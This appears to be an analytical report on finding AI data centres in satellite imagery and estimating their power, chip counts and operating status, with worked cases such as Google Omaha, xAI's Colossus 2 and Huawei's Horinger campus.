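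Bitcoin mines are harder to rule out than warehouses because, like AI data centres, they fill large halls with hot computers. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a thermal image of a mine in Rockdale that shows cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards. Backup generators help distinguish the two, since miners can stop work when the power fails and often don't buy generators. But owners can convert mines to AI. Lake Mariner, in New York state, was a bitcoin mine before its owner added AI halls, and it is now in Epoch AI's register.

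Ordinary cloud data centres have all three features too, but AI data centres have more cooling for their size because AI chips produce much more heat per rack. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the register entry for a campus in Inner Mongolia, uses this difference to classify the campus's three zones. The west and south zones have enough cooling for AI, and the north zone doesn't. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) also relies on Huawei documents, which indicate that the campus has servers designed mainly for training and running large models. The images support that conclusion, but many other kinds of computing would also need dense cooling.

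### Designs by company and country

A photointerpretation key works best for companies that reuse the same building design. Amazon builds long rows of similar halls, so an analyst who has seen one of its campuses has a good chance of recognising another. Meta's designs vary more. Its Prometheus data centre in Ohio combines weatherproof tents, space in other companies' data centres and Meta's traditional buildings, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. An analyst looking only for the traditional buildings would miss the tents.

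Cooling equipment varies even within a site. Colossus has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, while OpenAI's Abilene site has long rows of chillers with 24 fans each. Power equipment may be off-site. For Colossus 2, xAI installed gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster.

Substations vary more by country. American ones are usually in the open, while Chinese ones are often inside a rectangular building and can be recognised by the cables coming out of it. Operators in the United Arab Emirates also put some indoors, partly to protect the equipment from heat. An analyst trained on American sites could therefore wrongly conclude that a Chinese or Emirati site has no substation. The CIA course's warning about negative evidence applies here, and the remedy is to collect confirmed examples from each country.

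### From cleared land to a working hall

The Federation of American Scientists divides construction into eight stages: site clearing, data hall planning, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, installation of cooling and power equipment, and commissioning, when engineers test the site and bring it into use. Free images show the clearing and the roof but not the equipment, and most commissioning happens indoors.

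Before the roof goes on, a satellite can also photograph the floor of the hall. The Federation suggests that markings on the foundations might show how many rows of racks the builder plans. This would be one of the few direct clues to the layout inside, but an analyst has to know about the site early enough to obtain the image.

The Federation tested this approach at Ajman, where imagery contradicted Khazna's April 2025 claim about the steelwork. The full sequence is more favourable to the company than that one claim:

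| Date of image | Visible on the site | What Khazna announced |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2024 | Two fenced yards, vehicles and storage units | Nothing yet |
| 14 October 2024 | Outline of the site and the start of a road | On 15 October: work had begun, and the centre would operate by the third quarter of 2025 |
| 3 April 2025 | Unfinished foundations | On 21 April: "steel structures" complete, first phase due in December 2026 |
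| 22 August 2025 | Steelwork nearly complete, with foundations still exposed at the eastern end | – |
| 13 November 2025 | Roof well advanced | – |

The images confirm that work had begun when Khazna said it had. They also show that the original opening date was unrealistic, since the hall had no roof in late August 2025. The new date of December 2026, announced together with the steelwork claim, was consistent with the pace of building. Data centres usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so an analyst could have doubted the first date without any images, but the images showed how far behind the site was.

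Ajman also shows how little an early image reveals. Nobody looking at the fenced yards in May 2024 would have had reason to expect a data centre rather than more of the housing going up just to the east.

The features in the key appear late in construction. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site*, the entry for an Amazon campus in Mississippi, dates the start of land clearing to October 2023. Workers were still installing generators and chillers on the first five buildings in March 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that those buildings were operating by late June. An outsider relying on the key alone could have identified the site about three and a half months before it opened, more than 17 months after work began. A treaty partner who wanted earlier warning would need other information about what the cleared land was for.

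### How far the key meets Maynard's conditions

Maynard's four conditions for an industrial key help explain where a key for AI data centres works. At most large AI data centres, the important objects are separate and visible in commercial images at 30 to 50 centimetre resolution when the sky is clear.

Amazon's standard building is the main exception. It lacks the key's most informative feature, obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Amazon is one of the largest owners of AI chips, but Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat.

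Generators and transformers easily meet the condition of a constant function, though a substation beside a data hall may supply another customer. Cooling equipment is harder to identify because different types look alike. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated a power capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI later learned what the units were. The mistake affected the power estimate but not the identification of the site, since either type of unit would have suggested a data centre.

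Epoch AI publishes dated images of the sites it covers, with the cooling, power equipment and buildings outlined, so that users can compare new sites with known examples. The images are arranged by site, however, so a user trying to identify an unfamiliar cooling unit has to look through many entries to find a match. Epoch AI has checked its power estimates against reference figures but does not report how often it identifies buildings correctly. The Cold War keys also came without accuracy figures for identification.

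Maynard's last condition was that the visible objects represent enough of the operation. A data centre's visible objects meet this condition for its power supply, because nearly all the electricity that enters the chips leaves as heat. They show much less about who owns the chips or what the chips are computing, which analysts usually have to learn from documents.

### Finding Amazon's buildings in Mississippi

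The key describes what to look for but not where to look. Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports, commercial databases, social media and its own earlier research. For example, it learned of Amazon's data centres in Mississippi from The New York Times, and then read that some were in Madison County.

Its researchers then searched satellite images of a large part of the county and noticed a big area of freshly cleared land. When they zoomed in, they found several long buildings that could have been data centres. The design matched that of an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana.

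The researchers had no address, so they needed imagery to find the data centre. But the news report had already narrowed the search to Madison County, which covers about 1,900 square kilometres. That is less than 0.1% of the contiguous United States, which covers roughly 8 million. At $15 per square kilometre, the low end of the Federation's price range, high-resolution images of the county would cost about $29,000. Images of the contiguous United States would cost about $120 million and would soon be out of date.

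The comparison with Indiana succeeded for much the same reason as the identification of the bomber crates on the Kasimov. In both cases, analysts had a confirmed example and the design had not changed. They did not need to identify the type of cooling, which the register still lists as "unknown" for Madison. Analysts would have neither advantage if a company used a new design in an unannounced location.

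Epoch AI has also found sites without a report about them. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, its researchers came across data centres belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. Data centres cluster near power lines and fibre networks, so it makes sense to search near known sites. However, the researchers were searching New Albany because of information about Meta.

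If a search of images fails, Epoch AI uses AI tools to look for documents, which often give a more precise address. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel generators pollute, and the application may include blueprints, the number of buildings and the owner's name. Reeves similarly relied on Soviet newspapers to trace the power supply to Verkh Neyvinsk, but Soviet censors tried to keep such information out of print, whereas county permit offices make their files public.

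*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) relies even more on existing records. Its researchers started with commercial listings, then used high-resolution images to check that each address fell on a building that "could reasonably be" a hyperscale (very large) data centre. Standard designs made this check easier. The researchers warn that an address may belong to a different building on the campus and that both the records and the images may be old.

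The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can find data centres from imagery alone, because the halls may be too generic. Epoch AI's experience is consistent with that view, since its researchers found buildings within a county or a business park after learning from other sources where to start. A government with its own satellites and many more analysts could search much larger areas, but it would have the same difficulty telling data centres from other buildings by their roofs.

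### How much of the world's AI compute the register covers

Epoch AI counts a group of buildings as one data centre if they are near each other, usually within 10 kilometres, contain AI chips and have the same operator or chip owner. It includes sites under construction but leaves out most that opened before 2024. In November 2025 the register had 13 sites, all in the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated that they accounted for about 15% of the H100-equivalents delivered to customers, or 2.5 million of roughly 15 million. The remaining 12.5 million or so were elsewhere, enough to fill 125 sites with 100,000 each.

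By 16 September 2026 the register covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 3 December the estimate was 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, so the two-point rise is tiny compared with the uncertainty. The share rose only slightly even though at least 13 sites were added, probably because new entries tend to be smaller and the world total keeps growing.

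The calculation is simple:

coverage = estimated compute at registered sites ÷ estimated compute worldwide

The worldwide total comes from Epoch AI's ledger of chip sales, and the other figure comes mostly from estimates of each site's power and chip type. Errors in two separate sets of estimates therefore affect the result, which helps to explain the wide interval. At the low end of the interval, the register would be missing more than two-thirds of the world's AI compute, and at the high end about a fifth.

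Coverage is a share of computing capacity, so the largest sites count most. Colossus 2 alone has nearly 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about as many as 30 sites of 50,000 each. This suits anyone who wants to know where the biggest training runs could take place, but coverage can be high even when many sites are missing. Coverage cannot reach 100% under the present rules, because some AI chips are in older data centres that the register excludes.

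Epoch AI's coverage figure measures the share of the world's compute that is on the register, not the chance of finding a hidden site. Suppose the register held every announced data centre and no secret ones, and the secret ones had 5% of the world's compute. Coverage would be 95%, but the search would have found none of the secret sites. To measure the chance of finding one, someone would have to test the search on sites whose locations the searchers did not know. The coverage figure is still useful for studying an industry that announces most of its projects.

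Coverage is probably lower in countries with fewer public permits. Cottier and Bye describe Horinger as one of China's largest data centres by AI compute, but its 81,000 H100-equivalents are less than 5% of the roughly 1.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates China has obtained through imports, smuggling and its own production. ChinaTalk's estimate is very uncertain, and many of the chips may be in smaller sites, but an American-style search of news and permits would be a poor way to find them.

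### Missing sites and changing entries

Epoch AI acknowledges that it may miss many data centres under 100 megawatts, which together could hold a significant amount of AI compute. Some are inside existing offices or industrial buildings, with little new equipment outdoors. The large Colossus site also uses an existing building, a former appliance factory, but its turbines and cooling equipment made its new purpose obvious. A five-megawatt installation in a similar factory might need only a few extra cooling units, which would not look unusual.

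Entries also change as evidence improves. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a public changelog, shows that the estimate for Huawei's site at Wuhu rose from 76,000 to 97,000 H100-equivalents on 1 November 2026, then fell to 53,000 five days later. The second revision came after Epoch AI added several less powerful models to its estimate of the chips inside. The power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts, so the entry for the buildings and their equipment changed much less than the entry for the chips.

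The register's ownership entries are also provisional. In October, with no change to the building, Epoch AI changed the listed chip owner at one Chinese site from the data-centre company VNET to ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok, and marked the new name "speculative". The register lists Anthropic as the user at Madison, also marked "speculative", which follows Bigelow's advice to show doubt in the caption.

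In the Madison entry, Epoch AI projects that two more buildings will raise capacity from 214,000 to 300,000 H100-equivalents by March 2027 but leaves IT power at 284 megawatts, which looks like a simple oversight. Seven buildings would need about 400 megawatts at the same power per building as the first five. Users can find such mistakes because Epoch AI publishes the dates and figures behind each estimate.

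Gaps between images are less obvious. The Madison entry draws on only three high-resolution images. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which charts Epoch AI's figures, marks each date when someone examined a site and warns that where the marks are sparse, "the line between them is inference". The CIA's Industrial Register fell behind because it had too few staff. Epoch AI has software to help, but it has to keep up with sites that can add hundreds of megawatts in a year.

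### Searching with software

Automated search could reduce dependence on news and permits. The Federation of American Scientists considered automated detection of data centres "primarily conceptual", partly because it would require many training images and a way to exclude other industrial buildings. A September 2026 benchmark shows that part of the task is now possible.

In *Infra-Bench CLS*, Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues (2026) collected 18,756 satellite images of infrastructure from around the world, using labels from the volunteer-made map OpenStreetMap. They trained seven AI models to sort the images by type of infrastructure and reported results for ten types, including airports, power plants and data centres. They kept the training and test images in separate 200-kilometre blocks so that a model could not do well simply by learning a site's surroundings.

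They scored the results with F1, which combines precision, the share of a model's identifications that are correct, with recall, the share of real examples that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best model, DINOv3, scored 77.6% on data centres, higher than on any other type of site except airports and railway stations. DINOv3 is a general image model trained on 1.7 billion ordinary pictures from the web, and Guthrie and colleagues trained it further on the satellite images. This is a good result at a resolution of 10 metres, where even a large cooling-tower fan is smaller than a pixel.

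The models did much worse on substations. The best scores were 38.8% for substations on the long-distance transmission network and 33.0% for those that distribute power locally. Part of the difficulty was telling the two kinds apart, and the labels were also unreliable. When Guthrie manually checked a sample in Maine and New Hampshire, only 42% of the substations clearly belonged to one kind. The scores therefore understate how often a model detected a substation of either kind, but they give little support for using substations to confirm a data centre in 10-metre imagery.

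The benchmark also leaves out the hardest comparison, since none of its ten types is a warehouse or a factory. A model might recognise data centres largely by their big pale roofs and still get a high score. Each image is centred on a site that OpenStreetMap already lists, so the models only had to classify known sites. A search would have to deal with millions of images that contain no infrastructure of interest.

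Each image in the benchmark covers 600 by 600 metres, so covering the contiguous United States would take about 22 million of them. Suppose the country has 1,000 large data centres and a model finds 80% of them while wrongly flagging only one in a thousand of the other images. It would find 800 data centres and raise about 22,000 false alarms, or nearly 28 for each data centre found.

Such a list could still be useful if analysts checked it against sharper images. At one minute per location, checking 23,000 locations would take about 380 hours, which is a lot for a small research group but very little for a government. The check would remove warehouses that the software had mistaken for data centres, but it would not find data centres that the software had missed.

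## From cooling equipment to power and chip counts

Analysts can estimate how much electricity a data centre's computers need by examining its cooling equipment, which has to remove heat as fast as the chips produce it. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI told 404 Media that his colleagues focus on cooling because they often have little other information about a site's power.

Epoch AI's power estimates have usually been accurate to within about 40%. Its chip estimates can be off by more than a factor of two if the analyst assumes the wrong chip.

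### From fans to megawatts

The analyst identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units, and measures each unit's fans and floor area. To convert these measurements into cooling capacity, Epoch AI collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of products and fitted a statistical relationship between size and capacity. The capacity of an air-cooled chiller depends mainly on its number of fans. Cooling towers need a separate model because evaporation lets one large fan remove much more heat.

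Two formulas then give the site's power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies, lights and other equipment besides the computers. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* gives a rule of thumb that cooling accounts for 60–80% of the electricity that doesn't go to computers. If a site has 100 megawatts of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.4, 40 megawatts go to everything else. Cooling would use 24 to 32 of those, leaving 8 to 16 for electrical losses, lighting and offices, which would also end up as heat. The cooling equipment would then have to remove 108 to 116 megawatts of heat, an overhead of roughly 1.1.

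Peak PUE is usually an assumption. Epoch AI uses 1.2 for very large operators such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has evidence of a different value. For an analyst who starts from the cooling equipment, using 1.4 instead of 1.2 raises the estimate of total power by 17% but leaves IT power unchanged, so it hardly affects the chip count. The choice matters more to an analyst who starts from a substation or power plant and has to derive IT power from total power.

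### Seven towers in Omaha

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI used these measurements to estimate a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 15 megawatts per fan.

A permit document gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. Engineers convert water flow to heat using the "cooling-tower ton", which corresponds to 3 gallons per minute and 4,396 watts:

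1. 144,480 gallons per minute ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons
2. 48,160 tons × 4,396 watts = about 212 megawatts

The estimate from the image was therefore less than 1% too low. But the permit states a flow of water, and the standard conversion to heat assumes that the towers cool the water by 10°F (5.6°C). If they cooled it by 15°F, the same flow would carry away about 318 megawatts. The match shows that Epoch AI estimated the towers' nominal capacity correctly, but the heat they remove in use may differ.

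The cooling capacity also does not directly give the building's IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the register entry for the site, lists 79 megawatts for each building. Dividing the cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts by an overhead of 1.1 would give about 190 megawatts, well over twice as much. Google may have installed spare towers, or allowed for very hot days or more powerful chips in future. The towers would look the same from above in each case, so an analyst who knew nothing else about the building could greatly overestimate its IT power.

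### From megawatts to chips

The formula for the number of chips includes two further overheads:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking in the same server as the AI chips. The IT overhead covers computing equipment outside those servers, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.14. For Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips used in many recent data centres, the product of the two overheads is 1.74.

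Each building at OpenAI's Abilene site has about 103 megawatts of IT power. A chip in a GB200 rack is rated at 1,200 watts, or about 2,090 watts with both overheads included, so each building can run about 49,000 chips. Each chip equals about 2.5 H100s, so two buildings would have roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's published figure of 255,000.

When a company discloses how many chips it has, analysts can also use the formula in reverse to estimate power. Epoch AI considers this estimate more trustworthy than one based on cooling equipment, but such disclosures are harder to find.

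When the company hasn't named the chip, Epoch AI looks at what the owner had recently acquired, allowing three months between sale and installation. For a Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes Nvidia B200s. For a Google building that opened in early 2026, it assumes a mixture of two generations of Google's own TPU chips. The method would be circular if it used Epoch AI's figures for xAI's chip holdings, because those come from its analysis of xAI's data centres. Epoch AI says it relies only on ownership data that is independent of its data centre analysis.

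Company statements can be misleading even when they are accurate. A GB200 contains two B200 chips, but according to Epoch AI, people in the industry who say "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 single B200s. Nvidia's data sheets also tend to list the speed for calculations in which many of the numbers are zero, which is twice the speed for most uses. An analyst who misreads either figure will be wrong by a factor of two.

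### How accurate the power estimates have been

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, depending on how the operator runs it. The Federation of American Scientists points out that images do not show how fast the fans turn. Epoch AI has found smaller errors in practice. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. Where it had some other figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. It calculates that 80% of its estimates of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, that range is 71 to 140 megawatts.

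The record is encouraging, but it is not a blind test, because Epoch AI initially had larger errors and adjusted the model partly to fit the same comparison data. Some of the comparison figures were themselves estimates calculated from the number of chips, so the model's results could match them even if both were wrong. A better test would be to publish estimates for new sites before their owners disclose the real figures.

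Comparing several methods can expose an error in any one of them. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources, including direct reports of the site's power and calculations from its cooling equipment and chips. They gave total facility power of 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 as the most trustworthy and consistent value. The highest figure is 29% above that, a modest disagreement for methods that start from such different evidence.

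Power equipment can also provide a check. At xAI's first Colossus data centre in Memphis, the Federation of American Scientists compared a substation of unknown capacity with a similar-sized one that the local utility had labelled as 150 megawatts on a satellite image. The Federation inferred that the unknown substation could also supply about 150 megawatts, which matched the additional power the utility had announced plans to supply. For the same site, the Federation cites Epoch AI calculations of roughly 200 to 500 megawatts and a published capacity of 300 megawatts. The calculated range includes the published figure but is wide enough to include many wrong ones as well.

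Backup generators are becoming less useful for estimating a data centre's power. Operators used to install enough of them to run the whole site, so analysts could estimate its peak power from an air-quality permit that listed the generators. Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centres increasingly have much less backup capacity than they would need to run the whole site.

The worst published error was at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts for one building. Counting the fans more carefully would not have corrected this, because the equipment itself was misidentified. Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) gives an estimate of about a gigawatt per building and 3.3 gigawatts for all four by late 2027, with a warning that these figures are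 more speculative than usual. If a gigawatt is right, the mistake inflated the estimate for the building by half.

### Why the type of chip matters

Two sites with the same power can have very different amounts of computing capacity. Dividing each register entry's H100-equivalents by its IT power gives the following figures:

| Site and date | Chips | IT power | H100-equivalents | Per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
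| Huawei Horinger, August 2026 | Ascend 910B and 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |
| Google Omaha, building 1, April 2024 | Google TPUs | 79 MW | 40,000 | 510 |
| Colossus 1, June 2026 | Nvidia H100, H200 and B200 | 340 MW | 276,000 | 810 |
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Google Omaha, building 3, June 2026 | Newer Google TPUs | 79 MW | 111,000 | 1,400 |

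An analyst who correctly estimated Horinger's power at 170 megawatts but assumed it used the same chips as Colossus 2 would estimate that Huawei had about 200,000 H100-equivalents there instead of 81,000. That error is larger than most errors in the power estimates. But some of the difference between the two sites may come from empty racks, because Epoch AI reduces its chip counts at Horinger to match a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the surrounding district.

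The middle entry, Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, shows the effect of mixing chip generations. Like Colossus 2, the site has B200s, but it also has older H100s and H200s, which do less computing for the same power.

Omaha is a clearer example because the owner and the power per building stay the same. Building 3 has nearly three times the estimated computing capacity of building 1, though each has 79 megawatts. Epoch AI expects a fifth building, also with 79 megawatts, to have about 400,000 H100-equivalents by July 2028, ten times as many as the first. These differences come from Epoch AI's assumptions about which chips Google had or will have available, not from measurements, and the buildings offer little evidence for or against those assumptions.

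The problem also affects sites with known owners, because each generation of chips does more with the same power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten, which implies that computing capacity per megawatt at the largest data centres has grown about 1.4-fold a year. An analyst whose information about a company's chips is a year out of date could therefore be wrong by 40–60% even with a perfect power estimate.

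Owners can also replace old chips with new ones. If the new servers fit the existing power supply and cooling, the site's computing capacity could double without any change visible in satellite images.

### The gigawatt claim at Colossus 2

On 17 January 2026, Elon Musk announced that xAI's Colossus 2 was operational and called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". He said it would grow to 1.5 gigawatts in April. Two days later, Epoch AI published a satellite image of Colossus 2 and replied that the site didn't have enough cooling to run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter.

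xAI's Colossus 2 had only 350 megawatts of cooling capacity, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026), which reproduces a Tom's Hardware article. Epoch AI expected the site to reach a gigawatt in May. The article includes no reply from xAI itself, only an answer from the company's chatbot, Grok, that the launch might be happening in phases.

At about 2.1 kilowatts per chip with overheads, 550,000 chips would need around 1.15 gigawatts of IT power. The 350 megawatts of cooling could support only about 150,000 to 170,000 chips. The claimed power was nearly three times the cooling capacity, which is more than the factor of two that specifications allow. Musk may have been referring to the site's planned size, but he described the gigawatt cluster as already operational.

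The S-1 of SpaceX, xAI's parent company, later supported Epoch AI. A company files an S-1 before it offers shares to the public. As quoted in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, SpaceX's filing lists a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 processors with 210 megawatts of "compute power", and a second of 110,000 GB300s with 220 megawatts. A further expansion would add at least 220,000 processors and more than 400 megawatts. Even with the expansion, the minimum total would be 440,000 processors, fewer than the 550,000 in the January dispute.

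SpaceX must be counting single chips as "GB200 processors" in the filing. The power figures work out to about 1.9 kilowatts per processor, but a pair of B200 chips would need 2.4 kilowatts even without the rest of the server.

By matching the filing to its images, Epoch AI reconstructed the site's growth:

| Date of image | Cooling equipment | IT power in operation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September 2025 | 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 MW | None listed |
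| 13 January 2026 | More chillers; first array of large dry coolers almost complete | 239 MW |
| 6 April 2026 | First array running; second about half built | 490 MW |
| 15 June 2026 | Enough for about 850 MW | 946 MW |

The site was not the world's largest by computing capacity in January. Epoch AI estimates that it had 278,000 H100-equivalents that month, and lists Amazon's New Carlisle data centre in Indiana at about 470,000 from late December.

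SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* came out before the filing, so its estimate was close to a blind test. It counted 119 chillers on 22 August 2025, two fewer than Epoch AI saw in September, and estimated their capacity at about 200 megawatts, enough for roughly 110,000 GB200 chips. The filing gave 210 megawatts and 110,000 chips for the first cluster. The estimates were very close, but SemiAnalysis also had to know which chips xAI was installing.

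The June figure of 946 megawatts comes from the filing, not from the cooling equipment. Epoch AI added the three power figures to get about 830 megawatts for the servers, then multiplied that total by 1.14, its figure for IT overhead. Its cooling estimate was about 10% lower, and an estimate from the site's gas turbines, about 900 megawatts, was 5% lower. Both differences are well within the method's usual error, so Epoch AI could reasonably accept the company's figures in June after rejecting Musk's claim in January.

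The turbines are a useful check because Colossus 2 has had no grid power. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, estimated from mid-May satellite images that the site had 59 turbines with a total capacity of about 1.3 gigawatts. Dividing that capacity by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives about 930 megawatts for the computers, close to both of Epoch AI's figures. At a site with a grid connection, turbines would account for only part of the power supply.

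Epoch AI's forecasts were less reliable than its estimates of what was already there. In November 2025, it expected Colossus 2 to pass a gigawatt of total facility power in February 2026. At the usual ratio of total to IT power, the site was still below 700 megawatts in early April and above 1.2 gigawatts by mid-June. The revised forecast of May fits those dates, but the original was more than a month too early.

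The forecast for February 2027 is harder to check with satellite images. Epoch AI projects 1.5 gigawatts of IT power but expects permanent equipment to cool only about 1.39 gigawatts. Mobile coolers would have to handle the rest, and an operator could bring them in or remove them between images.

### Heim and Pilz's objection

Heim and Pilz raised their doubts about chip type, chip quantity and power in 2024, before Epoch AI published its register. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they concluded that images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power.

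Later results weaken the part of the objection about power, at least for large sites with visible cooling. Estimates within a factor of 1.4 are precise enough to tell a 350-megawatt site from a gigawatt one. But cooling equipment indicates a site's power capacity, and Heim and Pilz were referring to its actual use. The Federation, which otherwise disagrees with them, also describes the cooling estimates as approximations of capacity, not exact measurements of energy use.

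Heim and Pilz were right about the type of chip. Epoch AI identified the chips in the table above from company disclosures, ownership data and availability, not from images. Since the chip count depends on the chip type, images alone give only a broad range for the count. Suppose an analyst estimates a site's IT power at 170 megawatts but doesn't know whether its chips resemble Horinger's or those at Colossus 2. If the power estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the site could have anywhere from 58,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents. The highest estimate is nearly five times the lowest, but it would be only about twice the lowest if the analyst knew the chip type. Even the wider range would rule out a site as large as Colossus 2.

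Visible cooling is also better evidence against a claim of large computing capacity than for one. xAI could not have run a gigawatt of chips in January with the cooling visible in the imagery, unless it had more that the satellite missed. But a company or government trying to exaggerate its capacity could install cooling units and leave them idle. Google's towers in Omaha suggest that even an ordinary operator may have far more cooling than its computers need.

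The accuracy figures come mostly from sites whose owners did not try to make the cooling less visible, whereas a government with something to hide would. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that a state could hide the extra cooling of an AI data centre fairly easily. It focuses mainly on small sites, because 5,000 H100s need only about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. If performance per watt keeps improving by 1.6 times a year, chips two years newer could provide the same computing capacity with less than 2.5 megawatts.

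## Signs that a data centre is running

A data centre can have all its cooling units in place and still be empty, because the servers may arrive months after the builders leave. SynMax (2026) flew a thermal drone over a campus in Vineland, New Jersey, on 9 March 2026. One 50-megawatt building, reportedly in operation since October 2025, looked finished but gave off none of the heat that SynMax would expect from a working facility. A second building, reportedly in operation since February, was still at an early stage of construction. SynMax sells construction monitoring, so it has an interest in finding that public records are wrong, but an ordinary photograph would have been enough to check its claim about the second building.

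### What analysts look for

In an ordinary satellite picture, the best sign of operation is a coloured smear on a cooling fan. Many high-resolution satellites record red, green and blue light a fraction of a second apart, then combine them into one picture. A wall stays in the same place, so its colours line up. A fan that makes two turns a second moves through 72 degrees in a tenth of a second, so its blades are in a different position in each colour. Cottier and Bye call these smears coloured "ghosts". Analysts need a colour image sharp enough to show individual fans. A turning fan doesn't prove that servers are running, because wind can turn an idle fan and engineers test fans before any servers arrive. Badly aligned colour records can also produce coloured fringes around a stationary fan, but the same fringes will appear along the edges of buildings.

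Evaporative cooling towers give off warm, damp air. In cold weather some of the moisture condenses into a white plume that an optical satellite can photograph. A plume is good evidence that a tower is working, once analysts have ruled out low cloud and steam from neighbouring plants. The lack of a plume is poor evidence that a data centre is idle, because a tower at full load may produce no visible plume on a warm, dry day, and air-cooled chillers never produce one.

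Parked cars, visible at 50-centimetre resolution, are the weakest sign. The Federation of American Scientists says they only suggest that staff are on site. They could equally belong to builders, since building often continues after a data centre opens. In October 2025, xAI's first Memphis data centre was operating but still had an unpaved lot that the Federation thought was probably for storage or construction.

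Most of a data centre's heat leaves through its cooling equipment, so in thermal images analysts look for warm chillers and transformers as well as warm roofs. Images taken at night are easier to interpret because the sun also heats roofs. Bare metal can look colder than it is because it gives off little infrared. A more serious difficulty is that engineers often test a new building with load banks, large electric heaters that draw as much power as the servers will. From above, a successful test would look much like a working data centre.

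If a site generates its own power, a thermal camera can also show which gas turbines are hot. But a turbine stays warm for some time after it stops, and it may have been running only for a test. Cold turbines don't prove the computers are off if the site also has a grid connection.

### Huawei's Horinger campus, building by building

Epoch AI used fans, vapour and cars to date the opening of three buildings at Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. It published a report on the site on 6 November 2026, and Cottier and Bye wrote a shorter version. The table covers the west and south zones, the two with enough cooling for AI. The last column gives Epoch AI's estimate of operating capacity on each date.

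| Date of image | West zone | South zone | IT power and H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2025 | Building 1 complete; shell of Building 2 under construction | Building 4 complete except for several cooling towers; shell of Building 5 under construction | None |
| 8 and 11 June 2025 | Coloured ghosts on some of Building 1's fans | Paving around Building 4 mostly complete; Building 5 still needs cooling and generators | 42 MW; 19,000 |
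| 5 March 2026 | Vapour above some of Building 1's towers | Towers added to Building 4, but no vapour, and a crane overhead | 42 MW; 19,000 |
| 12 May 2026 | – | Ghosts on some of Building 4's fans and cars in front; Building 5 almost complete | 87 MW; 41,000 |
| 7 June 2026 | Building 2 complete, with construction equipment around it | – | 87 MW; 41,000 |
| 18 August 2026 | Building 3 not begun | Ghosts on some of Building 5's fans; Building 6 under construction | 170 MW; 81,000 |

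In March 2026, vapour was visible above Building 1 but not above Building 4. A lack of vapour would normally mean little, but the two buildings had similar equipment and were seen on the same day in the same weather. Epoch AI concluded only that Building 4 was not yet operating at full capacity. The comparison supports no stronger conclusion, because a few racks could have been running without producing a visible plume.

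Each opening date is the date of the first image with convincing signs, so the building may have opened earlier. Building 4 probably opened in the 68 days between the March and May images, and Building 5 in the 98 days between the May and August images. For Building 1, the gap between images was 107 days.

Building 2 had shown no signs of operation by August. According to a local government announcement, it completed an acceptance filing around 23 September. Epoch AI allows three more months for installing the servers and projects an opening on 22 December. Unlike the dates for the other three buildings, this one is a forecast based on a document and an assumption about how fast Huawei works.

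The opening dates also affect the chip estimate. Epoch AI assumed that chips go into service four months after Huawei sells them, and used its sales ledger to work out which models were available for each building. It assigned a mixture of the Ascend 910B and the newer 910C to Building 1 and only 910Cs to the others, for a total of about 8,000 and 105,000 chips respectively. If Huawei filled a building much earlier or later than Epoch AI thinks, the mixture could be wrong.

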